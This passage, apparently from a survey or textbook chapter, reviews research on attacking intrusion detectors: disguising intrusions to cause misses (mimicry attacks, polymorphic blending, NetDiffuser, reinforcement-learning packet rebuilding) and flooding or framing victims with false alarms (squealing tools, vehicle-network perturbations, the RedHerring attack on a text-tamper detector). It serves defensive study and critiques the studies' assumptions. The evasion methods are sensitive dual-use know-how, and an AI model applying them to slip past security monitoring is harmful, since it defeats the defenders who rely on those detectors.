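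An attacker who targets availability wants to cause false alarms that are expensive for the defender. The average blocked connection costs the company $500, but blocking the connection a large customer uses to place orders might cost $20,000. The company should then block that customer only if *p*, the probability that the connection is malicious, exceeds 20,000 / 70,000, or about 29%. A detector set for the average case blocks at about 1%, so the attacker has to do much less to make the customer look suspicious enough to block.

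A defender can do better by assigning different costs to different machines and customers, as the cost function in Barreno and colleagues' game allows. This helps only where the defender knows what is valuable, and it does not correct the probabilities. Because the attacker moves second, the defender also has to consider the worst response to each threshold. A low threshold makes it harder for intruders to disguise themselves, but it also makes it easier for anyone to get harmless traffic blocked.

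### What the field evidence says about alert load

The example network's 8% is high by at least one measurement. Ndichu and colleagues' review of alert screening cites a study of a single large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At $10 an alert, finding one such alert there would cost around $100,000 in analysts' time. That is more than the $50,000 cost of a miss in the example, so reading every alert would not be worthwhile. The 0.01% comes from one organisation, however, and one attack can produce many alerts or only a few.

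Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue using three quantities: the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge malicious, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy between the start of a shift and a later time. Fatigue sets in when one or more of these exceeds what a site can tolerate. In the example with the lower threshold, analysts would leave 88% of alerts undecided, even if their judgement stayed perfect all day.

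An analyst's accuracy over a shift is much harder to observe than a backlog, and the best-known evidence on it is self-reported. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed analysts for *99% False Positives* (2022). Ndichu and colleagues, citing that study, report that the analysts perceived their decisions getting worse under sustained false alarms, though the interviews did not measure any decline. They also cite the study for coping habits such as suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the severity scores that tools assign. These habits save time, but an attacker who knows about them can aim for the kinds of alert that analysts no longer read.

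Surveys cover more people, but their questions usually address false alarms only indirectly. For the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Crowley surveyed 444 people who worked in security monitoring or operations and asked 69 senior executives a separate set of questions. In its announcement, the SANS Institute (2026) summarised the practitioners' complaint as too many unconnected alerts and too little shared context. But when practitioners named their main challenge, the most common answer was a lack of skilled staff, at 14%, so at most 14% can have named alert volume. Executives most often named a lack of visibility across the organisation, at 24%.

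Lemon's 2025 survey, also for SANS, instead found that false positives were the leading operational burden. The two results need not conflict, because teams with the same backlog of unread alerts may blame either too few analysts or too many false alarms, depending partly on the choices in the questionnaire. Neither survey measured how many alerts were false.

Crowley also asked what prompts a response. Respondents cited endpoint security alerts (86%), automated alerts from central log systems (78%) and reports from users (77%). The last figure suggests that many security teams still learn of problems from the people affected, although users also report problems that a detector has already caught. The most common performance measure, used by 70%, was the number of incidents handled. It excludes undetected intrusions and time spent on false alarms, so an attack that causes either kind of error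 could succeed without changing it.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded one security tool's output at a real company over a week that included a simulated attack. Six of the tool's rules raised 15,060 alerts, or about 2,150 a day. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 45 full-time analysts. The company also had other security tools.

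Risk-based alerting can reduce such a queue without machine learning by combining weak signals about the same machine or user. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic might each be innocent, but if all three occur on one computer within a day, malware is a reasonable suspicion. Uetz and colleagues used this idea to rank alerts so that analysts can start with the riskiest and continue until they run out of time. Analysts therefore don't have to choose a threshold that fits the day's workload. The scores combine an alert's severity with how many alerts occur close together, how varied they are, how rare their type is and how irregular their timing is.

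On eight datasets from one company and four test environments, the combined ranking put a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, against 72% for ranking by severity alone. This large improvement may still not be enough for a team with a very long queue. If there are 15,000 false alerts in a week, about 1,200 of them would still rank above the average true alert, compared with about 4,200 under the severity ranking. Analysts who can read 120 alerts a day would need ten days to read those 1,200.

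Organisations that use risk-based alerting have reported improvements that Uetz and colleagues describe as anecdotal. One reported that its "true positive rate" rose from 7.07% to 33%, and another that its "false positive rate" fell from 78% to 48%. Both rates are presumably shares of alerts, as precision is, because a detector that flagged 78% of all harmless traffic would be useless. Uetz and colleagues did not test analysts. They assumed that every alert takes the same time to read, and inferred from better rankings that risk-based alerting could reduce fatigue.

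Field tests are scarce more generally. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI methods for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from real operations. Most of the rest used public test data, simulations or other limited evidence. A method that removes false alarms from a recorded dataset may save analysts time, but someone still has to check which true alerts it removes when the traffic changes.

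### A detector that floods its operator without an attacker

Defenders can also greatly increase false alarms by accident. *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) studies detectors for small internet-connected devices, which have little memory. Engineers often shrink such a detector by "pruning", which sets most of its neural network's weights to zero, and then train it a little more. They usually check the result by its overall accuracy.

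Biswas trained five copies of a small neural network on CICIoT2023, a public dataset with harmless traffic and 33 types of attack, and pruned each in several ways. Uniform pruning removed 80% of the weights from every layer. The first layer had only 192 weights to begin with, and the 38 that remained left almost half of its filters with no input at all. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, but the share of harmless records that the detector flagged roughly doubled:

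| Detector | Harmless records flagged (average) | Standard deviation across five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 28.6% | 4.2 points |
| Uniformly pruned | 56.3% | 42.7 points |
| Pruned, first layer left alone | 30.8% | 6.4 points |
| Pruned by one threshold for the whole network | 34.0% | 8.0 points |

The variation between copies matters as much as the average false positive rate. Some uniformly pruned copies flagged more than four in five harmless records, while others stayed close to the unpruned rate, so an engineer who tested a single copy might have seen no problem. The damage was also easy to repair. Recalculating some of the network's internal averages on unlabelled training data, without changing any weights, lowered the false positive rate to 33.3%.

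Even the unpruned rate would be unworkable on the example network, where it would mean about 28,600 false alarms a day. Reading them all would cost $286,000, less than the $500,000 that ten misses would cost, but the company would struggle to find the staff. At 56.3%, the reading would cost $563,000, so the company would save money by ignoring the detector. These estimates apply test results to a different network, and Biswas warns that the damage figures are specific to the benchmark.

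The uniformly pruned detector missed fewer attacks than the unpruned one, but it often gave the wrong name to the attacks it flagged. Biswas used some of the copies to find attack types that pruned detectors handled badly, then tested the other copies on those types. The uniformly pruned detectors mislabelled 72% of that traffic, compared with 47% for the unpruned ones, while both called a little under a fifth of it harmless. Counting verdicts only as hostile or harmless hides this difference, because a misnamed attack still counts as a true positive. But an analyst who responds to the wrong kind of attack may lose time.

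An attacker who knew how the engineers had pruned the detector could choose attack types that it tends to mislabel and send them into a queue already full of false alarms. Biswas hypothesises that constant false alerts would make staff more dismissive, but measured the detectors' verdicts, not the operators' behaviour.

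## Causing misses at run time: disguising an intrusion

An intruder who cannot influence the training data can still change many of the intrusion's features, such as the connection's duration and the number and size of its packets. The disguise succeeds if it brings the detector's score below the threshold and the intrusion still works.

### What the intruder has to solve

Let *z* be the planned intrusion, written as a series of packets, and let *φ*(*z*) be the list of features that the detector's software computes from those packets. The intruder looks for an altered series *z*′ that makes the score *s*(*φ*(*z*′)) as low as possible, under two constraints:

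- *z*′ is valid, meaning that two computers could really exchange those packets.
- *z*′ still does the harm that the intruder planned.

The search can stop at the first *z*′ that scores below the threshold *t*, because a lower score brings no further benefit. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually also require the change to be too small for a person to notice. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that closeness to the original matters little for network traffic, and that obeying the network protocols matters far more.

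An intruder often needs only one connection to get through. The detector in the example network misses 10% of hostile connections. If 22 attempts each had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 90% of the time (1 − 0.9²²). Real attempts are not independent, though. The detector classifies connections with the same features the same way, so the intruder has to keep varying the features. The 20 or so failed attempts also raise alerts, and an analyst who reads one may block the intruder before an attempt succeeds.

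The intruder usually can't see those alerts. If the detector only notifies analysts, the connection goes ahead whether or not it is flagged, and an intruder who gets into the server may not know that an alert is waiting for review. Automatic blocking reveals more, because a dropped connection suggests that the detector flagged it, although the server may have dropped it for some other reason. A defender who turns on blocking therefore stops more intrusions but also gives the intruder feedback on each attempt.

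Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, call this feedback an "oracle" and distinguish attackers who have none, a limited amount or an unlimited amount. The other four things that determine an attacker's power in their model are access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, and whether the attacker alters real traffic or only feature values. They object to studies that let an attacker make unlimited trials without being noticed.

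An intruder who gets no feedback from the real detector can train a substitute on similar traffic and adjust the intrusion until the substitute misses it. The real detector will often miss it too, which researchers call "transferability", but this is not guaranteed.

### Early disguises: system calls and bytes

Researchers developed the idea of such disguises in 2002 for detectors that monitor programs on a single computer. A program uses system calls to have the operating system open files, send data and so on. One type of detector records every sequence of *k* consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use, and raises an alert when the program makes a sequence it has not recorded.

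Suppose a web server normally makes six calls: open, read, close, accept, read, send. It opens its settings file, reads it and closes it, then accepts a visitor's connection, reads the request and sends a reply. An intruder who has taken control of the server wants it to open a password file, read it and send the contents out.

The direct sequence is open, read, send. With *k* = 2, the detector checks the pairs open–read and read–send. Both occur in normal use, so it raises no alert. With *k* = 3, it checks open–read–send, which never occurs in normal use, so it raises an alert.

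A longer window doesn't solve the problem, however. The intruder can have the server make all six calls in their usual order, but open the password file instead of the settings file and send its contents as the reply. Every run of calls, whatever its length, is then normal, because the detector records only the names of the calls, not which file the server opens.

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, called this kind of disguise a mimicry attack. They showed that an intruder can pad an attack with calls that have no effect, so that every window matches normal behaviour. Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002), in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, instead altered known attacks so that the shortest abnormal run of calls was longer than the detector's window.

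Polymorphic blending applies the same idea to the contents of packets. Some network detectors learn how often each byte value occurs in normal traffic and flag packets with unusual frequencies. In a toy example with three byte values, normal traffic contains 50% *a*, 30% *b* and 20% *c*, while a hostile message of ten bytes contains six *x*, three *y* and one *z*. The intruder encodes *x* as *a*, *y* as *b* and *z* as *c*, so the message becomes 60% *a*, 30% *b* and 10% *c*. Adding ten bytes of padding (four *a*, three *b* and three *c*) makes the frequencies match normal traffic exactly. The receiving machine also needs instructions for decoding the message, and those have to blend in too.

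*Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (Fogla and Lee, 2006) proves that finding the best such match is computationally hard in general, but shows how to translate the problem into forms that standard solvers accept. Worst-case difficulty gives the defender little protection if the intruder needs only some message below the threshold.

### Valid traffic that still does harm

To fool a detector that uses flow features, an intruder has to match the durations, packet counts and gaps between packets of normal traffic. These numbers constrain one another, so a researcher who edits them directly may produce a combination that no series of packets could have.

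Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, illustrate this with Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open for as long as possible. In their example, the server closes any connection after 30 seconds of silence, and the original attack sends packets 20 to 30 seconds apart. Three altered versions might all fool the detector:

| Shortest gap | Longest gap | What would happen on a network |
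|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 28 seconds | The connection stays open and the attack works |
| 18 seconds | 32 seconds | The server closes the connection, so the flow is harmless |
| 26 seconds | 24 seconds | No such flow can exist |

In an experiment that feeds feature values straight into the model, all three would count as successful disguises. Vitorino and colleagues say that various studies do this without checking whether the altered traffic is viable, which can make a detector look more vulnerable than it is.

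Someone who alters only a few features, to be safe, may make the opposite error and overlook disguises that a real intruder could produce by changing many features together. You et al. make this criticism of earlier methods that lock most features in place.

### Recent attacks and what they assume

Four attacks from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how much information the attacker has. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) assumes full access to the trained model. In the attack by You and colleagues, the attacker can submit traffic and see the detector's output. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors for small internet-connected devices and gives the attacker only a substitute model. In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025), the attacker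 uses side signals, such as the detector's response time, to infer which features matter.

| | Attacker's information | What the experiment changed | Public datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | The whole model | 16 to 30 feature values per flow | CICIDS2017, CICDDoS2019, UNSW-NB15 |
| You and colleagues | The detector's output | Four values per packet, from which the flow features follow | CIC-IDS2017, CIC-UNSW-NB15, NSL-KDD |
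| Debicha and colleagues | A substitute model | Three feature values per flow, plus others that depend on them | Bot-IoT, ToN-IoT |
| Ennaji and colleagues | Side signals | Feature values; it is unclear whether they sent real packets | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |

The simplest method, by Debicha and colleagues, computes the average duration, packet count and byte count of harmless flows, then moves a hostile flow part of the way towards those averages. If harmless flows last 12 seconds on average and the hostile flow lasts 2, a 5% step lengthens it to 2.5 seconds in the first round and 3 in the second. In each round the method tries all seven combinations of the three features. It stops when the substitute labels the flow harmless, or after ten rounds.

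To imitate an outsider, they split each dataset in half and trained the defender's detectors on one half and the attacker's substitutes on the other. On Bot-IoT, one tree-based detector's detection rate for distributed denial-of-service flows fell from 100% to 14%. On ToN-IoT, it fell from 96% to 38%, and all four detectors caught fewer than 10% of disguised backdoor flows. The average change in duration was around a second or less.

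These small changes had large effects, but both halves of each dataset came from the same recording. A real outsider would have to build an imitation of the target's network, and the imitation would probably match less well. Debicha and colleagues describe manipulating raw traffic, but their algorithm edits three numbers and holds the number of returning packets fixed. On many connections, extra packets would draw extra acknowledgements, which would change that number too. The researchers also did not test whether the disguised floods could still overwhelm a server.

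You and colleagues deal with the validity problem by building each flow one packet at a time. For each packet, their program chooses a header length, a payload length, a time gap since the previous packet and a set of flags. It can add padding but not remove content, so the original payload survives. The flow features follow from the packets, which rules out contradictions such as a shortest gap that exceeds the longest one.

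The program uses reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting towards those that earn more reward. It gains reward when the detector's output moves towards "harmless" and loses reward when the traffic rate drifts from the original or the padding grows. Because it plans for the whole flow, it can accept a poor score on one packet for a better result later.

Across six detectors and five types of attack, an average of 92.78% of the flows that a detector had caught got past it after the rebuilding. The figures ranged from 87.4% to 96.9%. The simpler methods missed slightly fewer flows. About 90% got past the random forest, against 96% for the most complex neural network. At the average rate, the example network's detector would catch fewer than one of the nine hostile connections it now catches each day.

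That result would not necessarily hide a long intrusion. If an intruder needs ten connections and each has an independent 92.78% chance of passing, all ten pass just under half the time. Otherwise, the detector raises at least one alert, which may be enough for an analyst to discover the rest of the intrusion.

The training also needs a lot of feedback: the program took about 4,000 practice runs to settle and used the detector's output at every packet. Someone who practised against a live detector would set off many alerts before the disguise was any good. You and colleagues point to earlier work on copying a detector with few queries, which would let an intruder practise offline. Their attacker is also supposed not to know which features the detector uses, but the program receives the detector's flow features as its description of the traffic so far.

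It is uncertain whether the rebuilt attacks still work, because You et al. measured how much they differed from the originals but did not launch them. The rate of the slow denial-of-service flows differed from the original by 33% to 63% on average, and that of the password-guessing flows by 40% to 76%. An intruder who guesses passwords more slowly can still succeed eventually, but a denial-of-service attack that depends on a particular rate may fail.

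### Reading the detector from outside

Ennaji and colleagues try to avoid using either a substitute model or the detector's direct answers. Their attacker makes small random changes to traffic and watches five signals: response time, processor load, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. The attacker then uses statistical tests to look for sudden shifts in these signals and for traffic features whose changes come shortly before them. These tests identified duration, total packets, and bytes and packets per second as sensitive features, which the attacker then changes to disguise an intrusion.

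The detection rate is the figure that matters for hiding an intrusion. The random forest's detection rate fell from 97% to 44%, so it missed 56% of hostile flows instead of 3%. Precision also fell, from 97% to 48%, but the two precision figures may be hard to compare because the share of hostile flows seems to have changed. The reported accuracy, precision and detection rate suggest that about one flow in eight was hostile before the attack and about half were afterwards.

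A more basic difficulty is that reading the detector's processor load and memory use normally requires access to the machine, although response times and dropped packets may be visible remotely. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the detector as one of the most protected parts of a network, and note that an attacker with access to it could bypass the defences anyway. Ennaji and colleagues call their method strictly black-box, meaning that the attacker sees nothing of the detector's workings, but it seems to assume more access than that label suggests.

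### Disguises that resemble ordinary traffic

A defender can place a second model in front of the detector to filter out disguised inputs. Such filters often look for feature values that are unusual for real traffic, because older attack methods alter a flow to get the wrong verdict without keeping its values realistic. Kumar and colleagues designed NetDiffuser to get past these filters.

The attackers first sort the features by how strongly they correlate in recorded traffic, and alter only those that are fairly independent of the rest. They also train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. To disguise a flow, they add noise to its features and let the model remove it. Between steps, they nudge the alterable features in the direction that makes the detector err. The next step of noise removal then pulls the flow back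 towards ordinary traffic.

Weak correlation between features doesn't guarantee that an altered flow is valid. Kumar and colleagues treat the smallest forward packet length as independent, but it can never exceed the average length of the same packets, however weakly the two correlate. They checked that the altered flows were statistically close to real ones and inspected some by hand, but did not turn the flows back into packets.

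Their comparison with an older method, which changes all the features in a single step, shows what the realism buys. The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network on UNSW-NB15, before and after a filter called MANDA removed the inputs that it judged to be disguised:

| Attack | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | – |
| Older one-step method | 16.4% | 62.2% |
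| The same method inside NetDiffuser | 65.7% | 46.8% |

The older method does far more damage than NetDiffuser when there is no filter, but less when there is one. The filter even makes the detector perform worse against NetDiffuser, presumably because it discards many inputs the detector would have labelled correctly. On CICIDS2017 the two attacks ended almost level, at 71% and 70%, so NetDiffuser's advantage depends on the data.

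Kumar and colleagues suggest that a moderate fall in accuracy is also less likely to alert the operators. But operators of a live detector don't know its accuracy, because nobody has labelled the traffic. The accuracy figures from Kumar and colleagues combine results for harmless and hostile flows. Since NetDiffuser can also be used to cause false positives, readers can't tell from these figures how many intrusions it hid.

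### What the other filters recovered

Debicha and colleagues built their own filter from 13 small models, each of which looks at a single feature and votes on whether someone has tampered with the flow. Votes from the more reliable models count for more. They tested two rules for combining the votes, Bayesian and Dempster–Shafer, and measured the average share of disguised flows caught:

| Defender's detector | No filter | Bayesian rule | Dempster–Shafer rule |
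|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 64% | 70% | 74% |

The filter recovers between 6 and 19 percentage points on average, which still leaves at least a quarter of disguised flows undetected. It can also backfire. When the attacker used a random forest as the substitute, the decision tree's detection rate fell from 50% to 39% with the Bayesian rule. The filter had trained on disguises from the same method that it faced in the test, so an intruder with a different method, or one who knew about the filter, might well do better. (False alarms that the filter adds are a separate cost.)

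Ennaji et al. tested an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats inputs that end up alone after a few splits as anomalies. They trained it on harmless and altered traffic together, and it caught only 16% of the altered traffic. They take this as evidence that their attack is nearly undetectable. But the method relies on anomalies being rare, so it may have failed because altered flows were too common in its training data. You et al. tested no additional defence.

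Kumar and colleagues tried a second filter, Artifact, which almost perfectly separated the older disguises from clean traffic on UNSW-NB15 but did no better than guessing against NetDiffuser on the same data. MANDA is also slow, taking 50 minutes to check 2,000 flows on their workstation, or 1.5 seconds each. At that pace, checking one day's traffic on the example network would take nearly 42 hours.

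### Whether real intruders work this way

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that this research has moved away from what attackers do. Many published attacks need the detector's gradients, which measure how its score responds to a small change in each feature, to determine what to change. According to the paper, real attackers get results with less effort by using guesswork and knowledge of their trade. For example, some phishing pages got past a detector through simple changes to their appearance.

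If that is right, defenders who prepare for elaborate optimisation may neglect easier ways in. Apruzzese and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that the sheer number of papers on attacks might persuade defenders that machine learning detectors are unreliable, a conclusion the researchers reject. They also cite a study of businesses that knew about such attacks but did not prioritise them, because no defence was truly effective in practice.

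Kumar and colleagues reply that full knowledge of a model is more realistic than it sounds, since many models are open source and an attacker can build a close imitation of others. This is plausible when a company runs a public model unchanged, but less so for a commercial product, since even the customer often doesn't know how it works, as Ennaji and colleagues observe. Kumar and colleagues also left tests with imitation models to future work, so they have not shown how much of their result would hold for an attacker who has only an imitation.

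The objection is also weaker against methods that need no gradients from the detector. Debicha and colleagues moved three numbers towards an average, and often found that a slight change in duration was enough. An intruder might discover the same trick by adding short delays and seeing what happens. In that case, the experiment has revealed a real weakness, even if nobody runs the algorithm.

Incident records also cannot show how often intruders disguise their traffic, because investigators study only the intrusions that somebody noticed, and a good disguise keeps an intrusion from being noticed. This makes the number of optimised attacks uncertain, but it is not evidence that there are many.

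Researchers could get stronger evidence by sending disguised intrusions across a working network, past a detector they had not trained themselves, and recording both whether each intrusion succeeded and whether it triggered an alert. None of the four recent studies clearly did this. Until someone does, their miss rates are best read as measuring how heavily detectors rely on features that an intruder can change. A defender can measure the same reliance in a detector before installing it.

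## Causing false alarms at run time: making harmless input look hostile

An intruder disguising a break-in changes their own traffic, but an attacker who wants a false alarm usually wants the detector to reject someone else's. For example, a merchant who wants a competitor's customers blocked cannot control how long those customers stay connected or how many packets they send, and making his own connections look hostile would get only those connections blocked.

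False alarms should be easier to cause than misses, though the attacker still faces the main difficulty of making the alert harm someone else. The attacker needs traffic that scores at or above the alert threshold, and most known intrusions already do. If a detector uses only flow features, a connection that copies the timing and packet sizes of a password-guessing attack should raise the same alert even if its contents are meaningless. To trigger an anomaly detector, the traffic only has to be unusual.

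### Whose traffic the detector rejects

An attacker can do harm by triggering alerts with harmless traffic that resembles an intrusion. This requires only access to the network and some idea of what triggers the detector. It works if people read the alerts, because each one uses up an analyst's time. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* adds that a stream of false positives can also slow the system down. Automatic blocking largely prevents this attack because it cuts off the sender. But if an office shares one public address, a single employee who sends such traffic could get all their colleagues blocked too.

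An attacker can also forge the packets' source address so that they seem to come from the victim. In Barreno and colleagues' scenario, the system then blocks the victim because it blocks any machine that seems to send intrusions. The attacker needs a network that lets packets with forged addresses out, and a detector that raises alerts on packets whose origin nobody has checked. The forgery achieves little unless software or a hurried analyst then blocks the address.

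Alternatively, the attacker can place suspicious content inside another party's data. Suppose the merchant posts a product review on the competitor's store and includes text that resembles an attack. Every customer who opens the page receives that text over their own connection. If a customer's employer runs a detector that reads web pages and drops whatever matches, the page stops loading for that customer. This works only if the site accepts content from strangers, the detector reads contents, and the response is to block or delete. Detectors that use flow features don't read the review, although a very long one would still increase the size of every page load.

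### Tools that set off signature detectors

Researchers used harmless look-alike packets to trigger false alarms in signature-based detectors long before they studied machine learning detectors. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, called the technique "squealing" and tested it on the detector Snort. One Snort rule, meant to detect a program that gives an intruder remote control of a computer, matched any packet that left the monitored network from a particular port with two particular flags set. Anyone who sent one such packet would trigger the alert, even if no computer on the network ran the program.

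Patton and colleagues wrote a tool that could produce traffic matching almost all of Snort's rules and so raise several hundred different alarms. They did not release it, but they knew of at least three similar tools by others. One of these, Stick, could produce 450 alerts from random addresses within two seconds, enough to take the analysts in the example network nearly four days to read.

They list several uses for false alarms besides wasting time. An attacker could forge the source of an apparent attack so that one organisation seems to be attacking another. Planted alarms could discredit a detector's records as evidence, because nobody could tell which entries described real events. An attacker could also hide an intrusion among the alarms, teach staff to ignore a type of alert, or corrupt what an anomaly detector learns.

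Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003), in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, used the same technique legitimately, generating traffic from a detector's attack descriptions to test detectors. They noted that existing tools did much the same to create an "alert storm", which desensitises administrators and hides real attacks. A defender can therefore use such a generator to find out how many alerts an outsider could provoke.

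Wressnegger and colleagues (2017) placed malware signatures in benign data, which caused antivirus software to remove the data. The attacker doesn't need the malware itself, only the byte pattern that the software looks for and a way to get it into the victim's files. For example, if an e-mail program stores a whole inbox in one file, and the antivirus software deletes or quarantines that file without asking, a message containing the pattern could make the victim lose every message in the inbox.

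These attacks exploit rules that match a few exact values. It is less obvious how to trigger a learned detector, because it weighs many features together and an outsider usually can't read its rule. But a learned detector also has no exact list of what counts as hostile, and a small change may be enough to make it flag harmless input that lies close to its decision boundary.

### False alarms on a vehicle network

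In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) measured the effect of this attack directly. The Controller Area Network (CAN) connects the small computers that run a car's engine, brakes, lights and instruments. These computers exchange short messages called frames, each with an identifier and up to eight bytes of data. Every computer on the network receives every frame, and nothing in a frame proves who sent it.

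The researchers used recordings from a real car running on a test stand. Six sets of recordings, one for each type of attack, contained about 1.5 million harmless frames and 50,000 hostile ones. The attacker sent random data in one set and false readings in the others, such as a wrong speed or a reverse light that seemed to be on. The researchers trained one neural network and four detectors based on decision trees to judge each frame separately by its eight data bytes.

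On unaltered test frames, the four tree-based detectors flagged about 0.2% of harmless frames and missed about 11% of hostile ones. The neural network flagged fewer harmless frames (0.09%) but missed 25% of hostile ones.

The researchers then altered the frames to cause errors, changing each byte, which can range from 0 to 255, by at most 1 or at most 5. They computed the changes from a neural network's gradients in three ways. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction that most increases the network's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same but starts from a random point within the allowed range. The researchers reused the altered frames against the tree-based detectors, which have no gradients.

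The results for the recordings with a false "reverse light on" signal show how differently the two errors responded:

| Detector | False alarms, FGSM or BIM | False alarms, PGD up to 1 | False alarms, PGD up to 5 | Misses, FGSM or BIM | Misses, PGD up to 1 | Misses, PGD up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| Random forest | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 39.3% | 92.7% |
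| Extra trees | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 14.6% | 50.3% |
| XGBoost | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 53.5% | 93.4% |
| Neural network | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 11.0% | 20.7% | 45.5% |

False alarms stayed rare in every scenario. The neural network had the highest rate of any detector, 1.8%, on recordings with a false engine temperature. This counts against Hossain and Moriano's conclusion that the neural network resists false alarms best, although it did better than the tree-based detectors under most of the other perturbations. The highest rates for the other detectors were 1.4% for the decision tree, 1.0% for XGBoost, 0.7% for the random forest and 0.5% for extra trees, a more randomized variant of the random forest.

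Misses were far more common. On the "reverse light off" recordings, the strongest perturbation made every detector miss at least 85% of hostile frames. Extra trees missed 99.7% there, despite the researchers' statement that its rate generally stayed below 60%. (The 100% miss rates on the engine-temperature recordings rest on only six hostile frames.)

The difference may arise because harmless frames made up 97% of the training data. A detector trained on such a mixture may classify a frame as hostile only within a few narrow ranges of values. A small change can then move a hostile frame out of those ranges, but will rarely move a harmless frame into one. If so, the resistance to false alarms comes from the training mixture and the limit on changes, and an attacker who could change bytes by 50 instead of 5 might succeed much more often. Hossain and Moriano cite an earlier study by Aloraini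 and colleagues that used the same three methods on harmless vehicle traffic and reliably caused false alarms in several models.

Even a low rate can be a nuisance on a busy network. The whole dataset covers about three and a half hours, so the car sent at least 100 harmless frames a second. If an attacker could alter all of them, a 1.4% rate would cause more than one false alarm a second.

But the attacker cannot easily alter all of a car's real frames. Hossain and Moriano assume someone who can imitate the car's own computers and inject look-alike frames under a forged identity, not someone who changes real frames in transit. The resulting alarms may therefore not be false. Changing a byte by 5 may change a speed or temperature reading, and the researchers say they don't claim that an altered frame keeps its meaning. If a frame carries a reading invented by an intruder, a detector is right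 to flag it.

### What NetDiffuser claims and what it measured

Kumar and colleagues present NetDiffuser as a way to cause both false alarms and misses. They describe an attacker adjusting a harmless flow until the detector labels it hostile and the system blocks it, which causes a severe denial of service for the victim.

The experiments don't test this claim separately, because Kumar and colleagues report accuracy only for harmless and hostile flows together. On CICIDS2017, where they used equal numbers of harmless and hostile flows, one version of the attack reduced a small neural network's accuracy from 95% to 70%, so 30% of its classifications were wrong. If the attacked flows had the same even mixture, the detector could have flagged anywhere from none to about 60% of the harmless flows, depending on how many of the errors were false alarms rather than misses.

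Even if the detector had a high false positive rate, the attacker would still need a way to alter the victim's flow. Kumar and colleagues give the average gap between packets as an example of a feature to adjust, but a customer's gaps depend on the customer's computer and the networks its packets cross. Barreno and colleagues point out that routers along the way can change packets and their timing, so an attacker who controlled a router could adjust the gaps. But that attacker could also discard the customer's packets without learning anything about the detector.

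### False flags from a detector that guards a classifier

Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, studied a detector with a different job. Many websites use a text classifier to recognise posts such as hate speech, and people try to get past it by changing a few words. A website can add an attack detector that looks for signs of such tampering and sends suspicious posts to a human moderator. RedHerring changes a text so that the attack detector raises a flag although the classifier still labels the text correctly. The moderator then sees a warning about an attack that seems to have had no effect, and may come to distrust the detector. (This is a third use of the name "red herring", besides the two that intrusion researchers already had.)

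The attacker in this experiment can submit texts and see the labels and confidence scores of both models. The attack works as follows:

1. Remove each word in turn and find the one whose removal most lowers the classifier's confidence.
2. Ask a language model for words that would fit next to it.
3. Try these in order, and keep the first one that makes the detector report an attack without changing the classifier's label.
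4. If none does, add the word that moves the detector's score furthest, and continue with the next most important word.

Rusert tested it on news articles (AG News) and on three collections of film reviews, using up to 1,000 texts from each. The three attack detectors all work by changing the text and watching how the classifier reacts. WDR removes words, FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms, and UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance that tends to mislead the classifier. Before the attack, they flagged between about 11% and 37% of texts that nobody had touched, depending on the detector and the collection. Afterwards, the shares were much higher:

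| Texts | Flagged by WDR | Flagged by FGWS | Flagged by UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 39% | 65% | 58% |
| IMDB reviews | 34% | 82% | 44% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 88% | 86% | 74% |
| SST-2 reviews | 92% | 85% | 74% |

Each percentage is an average over three classifiers, calculated from the detectors' accuracy on the altered texts. The false positive rates that Rusert lists separately are lower, apparently because most of them are increases over the original rate.

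The classifiers became slightly more accurate, by 3 to 8 percentage points on average. The search rejects any word that would make the classifier fail but accepts words that make its task easier. When Rusert dropped the requirement that the classifier stay correct and attacked the detector alone, the detector usually did slightly worse, but the classifier also lost accuracy. That would have defeated the purpose of causing false alarms, because a flag on a text that has fooled the classifier is a correct warning.

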